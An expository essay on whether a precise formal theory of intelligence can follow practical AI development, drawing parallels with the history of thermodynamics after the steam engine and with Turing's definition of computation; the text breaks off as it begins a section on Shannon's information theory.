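# Whether a Precise Formal Theory of Intelligence Can Follow Practical AI Development

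## What counts as a formal theory of intelligence

A formal theory of intelligence would consist of exactly defined quantities and mathematical statements about them that yield testable predictions. Physics has such theories for heat and motion. Intelligence has none that most researchers accept, and the engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly worked without one. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect such a theory to emerge, though they concede that the training methods behind current AI came largely from trial and error and that theory has little role in daily practice.

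*Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares today's AI with the steam engine, which appeared about a century before the science that set limits on turning heat into work. The comparison raises the question of whether some undiscovered law also limits AI, so that it will always need human guidance to find out anything new. Whether an exact theory can follow practice this time depends largely on what one means by a theory of intelligence, and people who debate this do not always mean the same thing.

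### The parts of a current AI system

Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn input numbers into output numbers. For text, the input numbers stand for words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, then passes the results through simple nonlinear functions. The multipliers are the network's parameters, also called weights. Engineers start with random weights, and training adjusts them.

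Training needs a collection of examples and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The usual procedure is gradient descent. For each parameter the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply (these slopes together are the gradient), and then it moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Simon and colleagues write the rule as

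$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\theta$ is the whole list of parameters, $t$ counts the steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\nabla$ stands for the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of a step. Take a toy network with a single parameter, which multiplies its input by $\theta$, and a single example, according to which the input 2 should give 6. Let the loss be the squared error. If $\theta$ starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05 the first step takes $\theta$ to 1.8 and the loss to 5.76; the second takes them to 2.28 and about 2.07. Further steps creep towards $\theta = 3$, where the loss is zero.

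A large language model is a network trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text, over an enormous body of writing. Its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the piece that came next. Such models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025). Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might contain a few hundred programming problems and score each model by the percentage it solves.

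The people who run this procedure can record every weight, gradient and loss value, and they know the update rule exactly. Simon and colleagues, who point this out, see complexity as the obstacle to a theory. The same update rule governs a network that ends up useless and one that ends up passing medical examinations, and nobody can tell from the rule which one a given training run will produce. An exact description of how networks are trained therefore already exists, but it falls well short of a theory of what they can do.

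### Definition, measure and laws

People use "theory of intelligence" to mean three different things. A definition states what counts as intelligence. A measure assigns each system a number. Laws relate these numbers to other quantities and so predict how a system will behave.

A science can have one of these without the others. Galileo measured temperature in 1592 by the contraction of air in a tube, and Fahrenheit invented the mercury thermometer about a century later, but physicists firmly established the conservation of energy only after 1850, according to the encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory*. Long before Galileo, people could tell that one bath was warmer than another without measuring temperature or knowing any law about it.

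One of many definitions of intelligence, from the physicist Max Tegmark, is the ability to accomplish complex goals. *What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025) adds "under constraints". Without that phrase, a book listing the best response to every possible situation would count as supremely intelligent, though it could not fit inside the observable universe. Real agents have limited memory, time and energy, so they must compress what they know into rules and work out answers as they go, which is much of what people mean when they call something intelligent. The addition seems to improve the definition, but it still can't be used to calculate how intelligent something is, because it doesn't specify how to measure complexity or which goals matter.

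The psychologist Edwin Boring defined measurable intelligence as what intelligence tests test, at least until further observation allowed a wider definition. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size, data and training compute. They neither define nor measure intelligence, since hardly anyone thinks intelligence is low loss on next-word prediction.

Perrier takes a strict definition of a measure from the representational theory of measurement, a branch of mathematics that studies when numbers can faithfully represent things. For the relation "at least as capable as", a score $m$ counts as a measure if $m(a) \geq m(b)$ exactly when system $a$ is at least as capable as system $b$. Such a score exists only if the relation is transitive, meaning that if $a$ is at least as capable as $b$, and $b$ is at least as capable as $c$, then $a$ is at least as capable as $c$.

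Comparisons of capability can be circular even in ordinary cases. Suppose three systems take three benchmarks. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. If "more capable" means "better on most benchmarks", then A is more capable than B, B is more capable than C, and C is more capable than A. No assignment of one number to each system can represent these comparisons. Averaging the benchmark scores would give each system a number, but the ranking would then depend on the weight chosen for each benchmark.

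Even a consistent ranking gives only an order, not the size of the differences. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) distinguishes the thermoscope, which registers only that one thing is hotter than another, from the thermometer, which registers by how much. It credits the chemist Joseph Black, around 1760, with the work that made the distinction possible. Thermometers could still disagree with each other. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes, gives readings for thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 but not in between. Where mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26. One approach in the notes is to prefer the instrument that makes the laws of heat simplest. If that is right, laws help to choose the measure, and someone without laws of intelligence has much less basis for choosing between two benchmarks that disagree.

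Vastola reports an argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that AI can progress without a definition of intelligence. The Wright brothers never had to define flying, and their machines plainly got better between 1903 and 1905. Vastola thinks this reasonable, and as a point about engineering it surely is. But the Wrights could measure their progress by minutes in the air and miles flown. Their case suggests that practice can do without a definition when there is an obvious measure, but it leaves open whether a theory can.

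### Carnap's method of explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem in the 1940s, when scholars disagreed about the meaning of "probability". He proposed explication, which means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves some theoretical purpose better. He called the old concept the explicandum and the new one the explicatum. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides the procedure into two steps. The first is to clarify informally which use of the word is at issue, with examples of what clearly falls under it and what clearly does not. The second is to introduce the new concept by explicit rules.

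Carnap judged the result by four criteria. The new concept must be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, though he allowed considerable differences. It must be exact, so that it connects with other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, which for an empirical concept means that many general laws use it. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria permit. His standard example is "fish". The everyday word once included whales, but zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, roughly that of a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. They gave up some similarity because the narrower group supports more generalisations.

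All four requirements are matters of degree, and they can conflict. The working definitions in Temple University's *A General Theory of Intelligence* follow Carnap's list and compromise where the requirements conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap stresses that there is no single correct explicatum, only better and worse ones for a given purpose. Sometimes the first step shows that one word was covering two concepts. Carnap concluded that "probability" meant both how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and that many of the scholars arguing about it had been discussing different concepts.

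Fruitfulness is the hardest criterion to meet. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) quotes Carnap's description of psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact series of tests. Everyone who took the tests got a number, but the psychologists dropped the quantity after finding none of the laws they had hoped would link it with other quantities.

Peter Strawson objected to the whole method, arguing that replacing a concept only changes the subject and does not solve the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once someone states them precisely. Similarly, if a theory of some exact quantity succeeded, a critic might still ask whether the quantity is really intelligence, and that question might or might not be clear.

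### An everyday sense of "intelligent"

People often call someone intelligent who learns quickly, such as a child who grasps long division after two worked problems without having known it before. One way to make this idea precise might be to count the examples a learner needs before it correctly answers 90 per cent of fresh questions on a task, then average that count over a fixed list of tasks. A learner with a lower average would count as more intelligent.

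The candidate has some difficulty meeting the similarity criterion. Chen, assessing the view that intelligence is learning efficiency, objects that many studies find children better at learning than adults, so intelligence would decline as people grow up. Zoologists also departed from ordinary usage when they stopped classifying whales as fish, but ranking most adults below their own children is a larger revision, and the laws it led to would have to justify it. Prior knowledge is a second difficulty. A language model trained on thousands of similar problems may need one example or none, and the number of examples it needs would then reflect its training data.

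The candidate is a count, but it is exact only once a mastery threshold is fixed, and the choice of threshold is arbitrary. In another of Chen's cases, one student learns fast at first and slows down near 90 per cent mastery, while another starts slowly but is quicker from there on. A threshold of 90 per cent can favour the first student and a threshold of 99 per cent the second. The definition also becomes a little less simple, because it must specify the threshold and a list of tasks.

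Chen finds learning efficiency satisfactory on fruitfulness, but he checks only whether researchers can test the concept at reasonable cost and whether test results match performance elsewhere. He presents these as practical signs of fruitfulness, and they are weaker than what Carnap asked for. Learning efficiency would be fruitful in Carnap's sense if, say, a formula that held for both children and networks predicted the count on one list of tasks from the count on a list of quite different tasks. Inspecting the definition cannot establish whether such a formula exists.

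This is probably why the criteria have not produced agreement. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applied four criteria modelled on Carnap's and defined intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen applied Carnap's original four criteria to six existing definitions and instead defined intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. In a survey that Chen cites, Wang's definition had the most support of nine, with 56 per cent of respondents agreeing with it.

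### What evidence could bear on the question

Judging whether a formal theory of intelligence is fruitful requires evidence, and the evidence is of very different kinds. Some scientific concepts that once looked as vague as intelligence does now have exact theories, while others, such as fitness and life in biology, still have no single agreed formula. These precedents can show that theory sometimes follows practice, but not which group intelligence belongs to. Mathematicians have written exact definitions of an ideal agent, so exact definitions are possible, but one that no machine can compute can't be used to calculate a value for a real system. Physics sets the minimum energy needed for certain operations on information. These limits apply to all devices, however intelligent, so they may have little to do with what makes some devices more intelligent than others.

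Experiments on neural networks come closest to the way physicists test theories, because a researcher can state a prediction and then train a network to check it. But learning mechanics, the theory that Simon and colleagues hope for, is a theory of training, and researchers could complete it without agreeing on what intelligence is. Test scores bear on whether ability is one quantity or many, but scores that rise and fall together are compatible with either. Researchers also argue directly about whether intelligence can have a theory as exact as that of momentum, and these arguments draw on all the other evidence. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the view that it can "rationality realism". The strongest case for a theory would be a single, exactly defined quantity that appeared in several of these lines of research, could be measured in working systems, and followed laws that someone had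 stated before the experiments were run.

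## How the steam engine led to thermodynamics

People who expect a theory of AI to follow the practice often cite thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* calls the laws of thermodynamics perhaps the best illustration of how fundamental ideas can come from long tinkering. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and steam engines had been draining mines for over a century when the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. But the engines depended on earlier science, and the theory drew on decades of measurement by people who were not trying to build engines.

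### Engines before a theory of heat

By the late seventeenth century, miners in northern Europe were digging deep enough for groundwater to stop them. Inventors who wanted to help could draw on experiments by Torricelli, Pascal, Boyle and others. *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam* (Carr, 2011) lists what the inventors had learned from these experiments, including that air has weight and that steam condensing in a closed vessel leaves a partial vacuum.

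Savery filled a closed vessel with steam and ran cold water over the outside. The steam condensed, the pressure inside fell, and the atmosphere pushed water from the mine up a pipe into the vessel. More steam, at higher pressure, then drove the water up and out. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, a piston hung from one end of a rocking beam, with a pump at the other. Steam filled the cylinder under the piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down, which raised the pump rod. Newcomen's first engine made 12 strokes a minute, each lifting 10 gallons of water 51 yards. Builders had put up more than a thousand engines of this type by 1800.

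The design wasted fuel because the same cylinder had to be hot to hold steam and cold to condense it, so every stroke began by reheating the cylinder. In 1765 James Watt, the instrument maker at Glasgow College, thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. Yamamoto's *Historical Development in the Thought of Thermal Science* dates Watt's patent to 1769.

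Mine owners cared about the cost of coal. The engineer John Smeaton compared engines by the pounds of water that each could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal, which engineers came to call the duty. Fifteen Newcomen engines that he surveyed at Newcastle in 1769 had an average duty of 5.59 million, according to *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine (Appendix G)*, and the best did more than twice as well as the worst. Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton also used duty to set their fees, charging mine owners according to how far their engines beat a standard of about 7.04 million, which came from trials of two older engines in Cornwall. The same treatise reports that they later faced complaints because the standard did not account for Smeaton's improvements.

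Carr converts duties into efficiencies by assuming that a bushel held 84 pounds of coal of average British quality. In the table below, the efficiency of the seventeen Watt engines comes from applying his assumptions to the average duty in *The Cornish Pumping Engine*.

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's energy that went into lifting water |
|---|---|---|
| Savery pump, measured in 1774 | 5.2 | 0.8% |
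| Fifteen Newcomen engines, 1769, average | 5.6 | 0.8% |
| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1774 | 9.5 | 1.4% |
| Seventeen Watt engines, 1793, average | 19.6 | 2.8% |
| Watt engine at Wheal Butson, 1792 | 33.0 | 4.7% |

Duty, the work an engine did per unit of coal, rose about sixfold from the average Newcomen engine to a good Watt engine, and nobody involved could have said whether it had an upper limit.

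### Heat and temperature

Duty relates the coal an engine burns to the water it raises, and does not include heat. A theory had to treat heat as a quantity, but until the middle of the eighteenth century nobody could reliably measure how much of it a body held. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) describes how followers of Aristotle had treated heat as a quality like colour, which could be stronger or weaker but could not be counted. Thermometers made that view hard to maintain, but people who used them still disagreed about what they measured.

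The popular theory was that heat is a subtle fluid, later called caloric, which flows from hot bodies to cold ones. The physician Herman Boerhaave held that equal volumes at the same temperature contain equal amounts of this fluid, while others held that equal masses do. Fahrenheit tested both rules by mixing mercury and water at different temperatures. The proportions that brought the mixture to the midpoint of the two starting temperatures fitted neither rule.

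The Glasgow chemist Joseph Black showed that one word had been used for two concepts, the quantity of heat and temperature, much as Carnap later did with "probability". He began with the fact that snow does not all melt at once when the weather turns warm. It keeps taking in heat from the air while its temperature stays the same. Black called this heat "latent" and measured it for melting ice (in 1761, according to *Joseph Black's Pioneering Discoveries about Heat*) and then for steam in 1764. He also found that different substances need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree, which explains Fahrenheit's result.

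Thermometers filled with different liquids still disagreed. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) why a direct experiment could not settle the disagreement. To check whether mercury expands evenly as the temperature rises, one must already know the temperature, which requires a thermometer.

The French experimenter Victor Regnault found a way round this in the 1840s. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. He could therefore prefer air without relying on a theory of temperature. Chang calls the wider pattern epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build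 a better one, and then correct the first.

### What Watt owed to Black

Black and Watt were friends at the same college, and Black measured the latent heat of steam the year before Watt thought of the condenser. Historians have argued ever since about whether Black's measurement led to Watt's idea.

In 1763, a professor asked Watt to repair a model Newcomen engine that ran for a few strokes and then stopped. Watt found that each stroke used several times the cylinder's volume in steam, because warming the model's thick metal took so much heat. He also wondered why condensing a little steam took so much cold water, so he piped steam into a vessel of well water until no more would condense. The water had gained a sixth in volume, so the steam had brought six times its own weight of water to the boil. Watt asked Black about this and learned of latent heat.

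*James Watt, Instrument Maker* presents Black's contribution to Watt's work as real. Black's explanation let Watt work out how little cold water would condense the steam without chilling the cylinder. But with so little water, the engine lost most of its power. To understand why, Watt drew on another scientist, William Cullen, who had reported in 1757 that water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum. The condensed water was probably boiling again in the hot cylinder and spoiling the vacuum. The University of Houston's account is more sceptical. It suggests that people believe Black supplied the key idea partly because we like to think that science leads technology. After Black's death, one of his students encouraged the belief by publishing Black's lectures with a dedication to Watt as "Black's most illustrious pupil". Watt denied having been Black's pupil, but he did not deny that latent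 heat was relevant to his work.

I think the disagreement is partly about which physical fact mattered most, and how the engine works offers some guidance. The condenser saves fuel mainly because the cylinder no longer needs reheating at every stroke, and Watt could have seen that waste without knowing about latent heat. Latent heat explains why condensing steam takes so much cold water, and why replacing each wasted cylinderful of steam takes so much fuel. Black's work probably helped Watt judge the size of the problem more than it helped him solve it.

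Watt built his engine before anyone had a theory of what limits an engine, but the people who developed steam engines did draw on science. Savery and Newcomen relied on experimenters' findings about air pressure, and Watt ran careful experiments on steam in a college where a professor was doing the same.

### Carnot's argument

Carnot complained in 1824 that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them were "directed almost by chance". He wanted to know whether the work obtainable from heat has a limit, and whether another substance, such as air or alcohol vapour, could do better than steam. His essay appears in English in *Reflections on the motive power of heat*, by Carnot and Kelvin.

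Mechanics already had a complete theory of machines driven by falling water, in which the same general principles covered every case. To get something similar for heat, Carnot ignored the boilers, valves and beams. He kept only a hot body, a cold body and a substance that expands and contracts. Work, he argued, comes from the passage of heat from hot to cold. If heat passes by direct contact between bodies at different temperatures, it does no work on the way, and the chance is lost. An ideal engine would therefore never let such bodies touch. Carnot imagined one made from a cylinder of air with a piston, which goes through four steps:

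1. The cylinder touches the hot body while the air expands. The air takes in heat and stays at the hot body's temperature.
2. With the hot body removed, the air goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The cylinder touches the cold body while the piston compresses the air. The air gives up heat and stays at the cold temperature.
4. With the cold body removed, the piston compresses the air further, which warms it to the temperature at which it started.

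At any volume, the air is hotter during expansion than during compression, so it pushes harder, and the cycle yields more work than it uses. Each step can also run in reverse, so if something else drives the piston, the engine carries heat from the cold body to the hot one.

Carnot's proof relied on this reversibility. Suppose a reversible engine gets 10 units of work from a certain amount of heat, and an inventor claims to get 12 from the same heat between the same two bodies. The inventor's engine could use 10 of its 12 units to drive the reversible engine backwards. This would return all the heat to where it came from and leave 2 units of work over. The pair could repeat this forever without fuel. Carnot took perpetual motion to be impossible, so no engine can get more work from the heat than a reversible one. By the same argument, all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures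 get the same work from the same heat, whatever substance they use. The most work that a given amount of heat can yield therefore depends only on the two temperatures.

Carnot did not know how the work obtainable from heat depends on the two temperatures. He compared heat to a waterfall, with the temperature difference as the height, but could not say whether a fall from 100 to 50 degrees gives as much work as one from 50 to 0. He used published data on vapours to estimate the work from a fall of a single degree. His unit of heat warms a kilogram of water by one degree, and his unit of work raises a cubic metre of water by one metre. For 1,000 units of heat near 78 degrees, he calculated 1.230 units of work with alcohol vapour and 1.212 with steam. According to his theory, the two results should have been equal, and they nearly were. The modern formula gives about 1.21. Carnot still wanted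 new experiments because he doubted the theory of heat behind his argument.

The doubts were justified, as Carnot's estimate of the limit for real engines shows. He estimated that a kilogram of carbon, which gives 7,000 units of heat, could do at most 3,920 units of work. The best engines he knew of, in Cornwall, did 195, a twentieth of that. But in notes he never published, he later equated one unit of work with 2.7 units of heat. At that rate, 7,000 units of heat could yield no more than about 2,600 units of work, so his limit was higher than the total energy of the fuel. He had assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes through a mill, so his theory did not rule out such a figure.

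### Energy, entropy and molecules

Carnot died in 1832 and had few readers until the engineer Émile Clapeyron restated his ideas and the young William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, took them up in the 1840s. Kelvin saw that they could give temperature a definition independent of any particular thermometer. What a reversible engine can do depends on the temperatures but not on the substance inside it, so a scale based on such engines owes nothing to mercury, alcohol or air. He proposed a first version in 1848. In the version he had settled on by 1854, two temperatures stand in the same ratio as the heat $Q$ that a reversible engine gives out at one and takes in at the other:

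$$\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}} = \frac{Q_{\text{cold}}}{Q_{\text{hot}}}$$

Air thermometers turned out to follow this scale closely, so Regnault had chosen well without knowing why.

By then there was evidence against the caloric theory, which held that heat is a substance that cannot be created. James Joule, a Manchester experimenter, had shown that friction in fluids generates heat. Kelvin, in his account of Carnot's theory, called Joule's discoveries extremely important but kept Carnot's assumption that an engine passes on all the heat it takes in, because he still thought it the most probable basis available. In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius replaced that assumption, saying that an engine turns part of the heat into work and passes on only the rest, and showed that Carnot's limit on efficiency still held. The proof needed a new premise. If an engine were more efficient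 than a reversible one, the two could be coupled to move heat from a cold body to a hot one with no other change, and Clausius took it as a law that this never happens.

If energy is conserved, the work done equals $Q_{\text{hot}} - Q_{\text{cold}}$. Dividing by $Q_{\text{hot}}$ and using Kelvin's ratio gives the limit in its modern form:

$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

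The temperatures here are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero and equal the Celsius figure plus 273. If steam at 100 °C (373 K) condenses at 40 °C (313 K), roughly as in the low-pressure engines, the limit on efficiency is 1 − 313/373, or about 16 per cent. With steam at 160 °C, which Carnot gave as typical of high-pressure engines, the limit rises to about 28 per cent.

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable with this limit, because they also account for heat lost up the chimney and work lost in the beam and pump. Carr and Cowart (2012), in *Thermodynamic Modeling of 18th Century Steam Engines*, estimated those losses for a Newcomen engine built in Yorkshire in 1823. The engine turned 1.3 per cent of the coal's energy into useful work, but 2.7 per cent of the heat in its steam into work, about a sixth of the limit. If the Watt engine at Wheal Butson lost the same shares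 in its boiler, beam and pump, it turned about 10 per cent of the heat in its steam into work. That is a rough guess, but it would mean that Watt's engine reached more than half the limit before anyone had stated it.

*Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) shows how Clausius used Carnot's principle to define entropy. A reversible engine that takes in 100 units of heat at 373 K does 16.1 units of work and gives out 83.9 units of heat at 313 K. Less heat comes out than goes in, but heat divided by temperature is 0.268 on both sides. Clausius named this quantity entropy in 1865. An engine as poor as the Yorkshire one, working between the same temperatures, does only 2.7 units of work. It gives out 97.3 units of heat, which carry 0.311 units of entropy, an increase of 0.043. Multiplying the unrounded increase by the cold temperature gives 13.4, the work lost compared with the reversible engine.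 The first law of thermodynamics is the conservation of energy. The second is that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls.

None of this required anyone to know what heat consists of. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann took up that question from about 1860 by treating a gas as an enormous number of moving molecules and applying probability to them. In a simple gas, temperature is proportional to the average energy of the molecules' motion. It is a macroscopic quantity, a single number that summarises very many small parts. Boltzmann connected entropy $S$ with the number $W$ of molecular arrangements that look the same from outside, a connection now written as

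$$S = k \ln W$$

where $k$ is a constant. Gas spreads through a box because the spread-out arrangements vastly outnumber the others. If each of 100 molecules is equally likely to be in either half, the chance of finding all of them in the left half is 1 in $2^{100}$, or about 1 in $10^{30}$. This branch of physics, statistical mechanics, explained why the second law holds. It arrived decades after Carnot and left his limit as it was.

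### What the theory depended on

Carnot could draw on decades of measurements by mine engineers, who had recorded how much water their engines raised and how much coal they burned. Payments depended on these records, so both parties had a reason to dispute careless ones. To find how far real engines fell short of his theoretical maximum, Carnot could look up the recorded performance of engines in Cornwall.

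The steam engine's output was also measured in a unit that applied to every other machine. Smeaton had measured the power of mills by multiplying the weight raised by the height it rose in a given time, so raising twice the weight half as high in that time counted as the same power. This put horses, waterwheels and steam engines on one scale, and Joule's experiments later put heat on it too. Carnot's proof needs such a unit because it uses the work of one engine to drive another and subtracts to find what is left, which is possible only if both engines' work is the same kind of quantity.

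Carnot's approach also depended on the limit really being independent of the mechanism. If steam had some advantage over air that no design could remove, he would have been wrong to ignore the machinery. His method worked because an engine returns to its starting state at the end of each cycle, so the changes inside it cancel out and only the work and the heat exchanged with the two bodies need to be counted. This is partly why his conclusion survived after the caloric theory was abandoned.

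The generality of Carnot's theory limited its usefulness to engineers. He could tell them to use the hottest steam they could manage and let it cool by expanding, and that alcohol vapour had no inherent advantage over water, but not how to build a boiler that would not burst. He himself warned that fuel economy was only one aim among several and should often give way to safety, durability and cost.

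## How computation, information and flight were formalised

Steam engines came before their theory, but other fields did not follow the same order. Mathematicians defined computation several years before anyone ran an electronic computer, though people had been calculating by rule for centuries. People had been sending telegrams for about a hundred years when Claude Shannon worked out how much information a channel can carry, and engineers took another 45 years to get close to his limit. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, while a few mathematicians and engineers were developing a theory of lift that the brothers did not use. In each case, someone had to decide what to leave out of an everyday idea before anyone could define it mathematically.

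### From human clerks to Turing machines

Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person. Businesses, governments and research establishments employed thousands of people to do arithmetic by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) calls the methods they followed "effective". An effective method, such as long multiplication, consists of a finite number of exact instructions and gives the right result after a finite number of steps. A person could carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity.

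People could search for methods without an exact definition of a method, because others could check whether a proposed method worked. Proving that no method exists requires such a definition, because the proof must rule out every possible method. The need for a definition arose in 1928, when David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") is provable, and they expected one to exist.

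Alan Turing learned of the Entscheidungsproblem in 1935 from a Cambridge lecture by the mathematician Max Newman. Newman remembered saying that a constructive process is purely mechanical, and perhaps that a machine could do it. This led Turing to ask what sort of machine that would be. He answered in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) by analysing a clerk who calculates on squared paper.

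Turing argued that the clerk's paper can be a single strip, because the second dimension is only a convenience. The clerk can use only finitely many symbols, since with infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart. He can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can see at a glance, for example, whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Only finitely many of his states of mind matter, for much the same reason as with symbols, and he can write himself a note if he needs more. Finally, one can split his work into steps so small that each changes at most one symbol, or moves his attention a limited distance along the strip, and perhaps also changes his state of mind. What he does next depends only on the symbols in view and his current state of mind.

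A simple machine can do all of this. It has a tape divided into squares, reads one square at a time, and follows a table that gives its action and next state for each state and symbol. Turing's first example starts on a blank tape and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving every second square free for rough work. The table below uses letters in place of his names for the states.

| State | Action | Next state |
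|---|---|---|
| A | Print 0, move right | B |
| B | Move right | C |
| C | Print 1, move right | D |
| D | Move right | A |

Such a table can be written as a string of symbols, and the string as a whole number. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its own tape and prints whatever that machine would print. It is a simplified logical model of the modern computer, which keeps its program in memory along with its data.

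Turing also used the numbering to prove that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it is circle-free, meaning that it goes on printing digits for ever. If a tester could do this from a machine's number, one could build a machine H that tests the whole numbers in order. For the first number that describes a circle-free machine, H prints the first digit of that machine's output. For the second such number it prints the second digit of that machine's output, and so on. Every test and every digit takes a finite time, so H never gets stuck and is circle-free. But H eventually reaches its own number, where it must print the digit that H itself prints at that place. To find that digit, H has to start the same calculation again, without end. This contradicts H being circle-free, so the tester cannot exist. Turing used this result to show that no machine of his kind can solve the decision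 problem. Hilbert and Ackermann dropped their optimistic sentence from the next edition of their book.

### Why the definition persuaded people

Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve the decision problem. To conclude that no effective method can, one also has to accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The thesis is also named after Alonzo Church, who worked at Princeton and published the same negative answer a few months before Turing, using a different approach. Church identified the functions that a clerk can calculate with two classes whose definitions don't mention machines or clerks: the "lambda-definable" functions, whose values come from a process of repeated substitution, and the "recursive" functions, which Kurt Gödel and others had developed.

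All three definitions turned out to describe the same functions. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) sets out the proofs that connect them. Stephen Kleene showed in 1936 that every recursive function is lambda-definable. In 1937 Turing showed that his machines can compute every lambda-definable function, and that every function they compute is recursive. The proofs form a loop, so a function in one class is in all three. Later definitions, some based on idealised computer registers or rules for rewriting strings, led to the same class.

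Many people see this agreement as very strong evidence for the thesis because the definitions look so different. If each had captured only part of the informal idea, they would probably have captured different parts. Definitions of intelligence, such as Wang's and Chen's, have not converged in this way.

The agreement between definitions probably didn't convince Gödel, though. According to a 1935 letter by Church, Gödel thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and he seems to have accepted the thesis only after reading Turing. His caution was reasonable, since several definitions can agree because the people who wrote them overlooked the same thing. Turing gave a separate reason to accept the thesis by arguing, from the limits of a person's eyesight and memory, that a machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by rote.

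The thesis is still not a theorem, because a proof that two definitions are equivalent requires both to be exact, and one side of the thesis is an informal idea. Turing wrote that all arguments for his definition are bound to be "appeals to intuition", and in 1954 he said of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". The logician Emil Post complained that Church had presented a working hypothesis as a definition, which hid the need to keep checking it. Since 1936, nobody has found a counterexample, meaning a method that a clerk could follow by rote but a Turing machine could not.

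Some logicians think that the Church-Turing thesis can be proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument by Saul Kripke, who treats a computation as a special kind of deduction in which each step follows from the instructions. If first-order logic can express every such deduction, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that each one has a formal proof, and Turing had shown that a machine can find every formal proof. But the claim that first-order logic can express every step of mathematical reasoning is itself about an informal idea, so Kripke's argument still seems to rely on intuition, though at a different point.

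### What computability leaves out

Turing's clerk never gets tired, makes mistakes or runs out of paper. The definition also ignores how long a calculation takes. For example, one method in elementary logic tests a formula by trying every combination of true and false for its variables. A formula with 300 variables has $2^{300}$ combinations, about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the method still counts as effective. The concept of computability therefore leaves out the limits on time and memory that Vastola considers essential to intelligence.

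Turing's account also leaves out insight. In the seventeenth century Leibniz had hoped for a method so general that people who disagreed about ethics or metaphysics could calculate who was right. Turing made exact the part of reasoning that requires no intelligence from the person doing it. This narrower account gave mathematicians a class of functions that does not depend on the choice of notation, and a way to prove that some problems have no method of solution. His success is encouraging for anyone who hopes to make a vague concept exact, but less so for a theory of intelligence, because he succeeded partly by setting intelligence aside.

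The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can compute by rote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, which rejects the common reading that no machine of any kind could outdo a Turing machine. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over the second, a quarter over the third and so on. After two moments it would have completed infinitely many steps, and it could determine whether any given Turing machine ever halts. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) argues that Church and Turing did mean to include machines, and quotes a 1947 lecture in which Turing called a "rule of thumb" process and a "machine process" synonymous. Whatever they meant, an analysis of what people can do by rote cannot establish what physics allows, so the thesis alone is weak support for claims about what no future machine could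 do.

### Shannon's measure of information

Telegraph engineers found ways to send messages with fewer symbols long before anyone had measured information. Morse code gives E, the most common letter in English, a single dot, and gives Q and X much longer signals. Telegraph companies later replaced standard greetings with short groups of numbers. These methods shortened messages, but nobody knew how much shorter messages could get.

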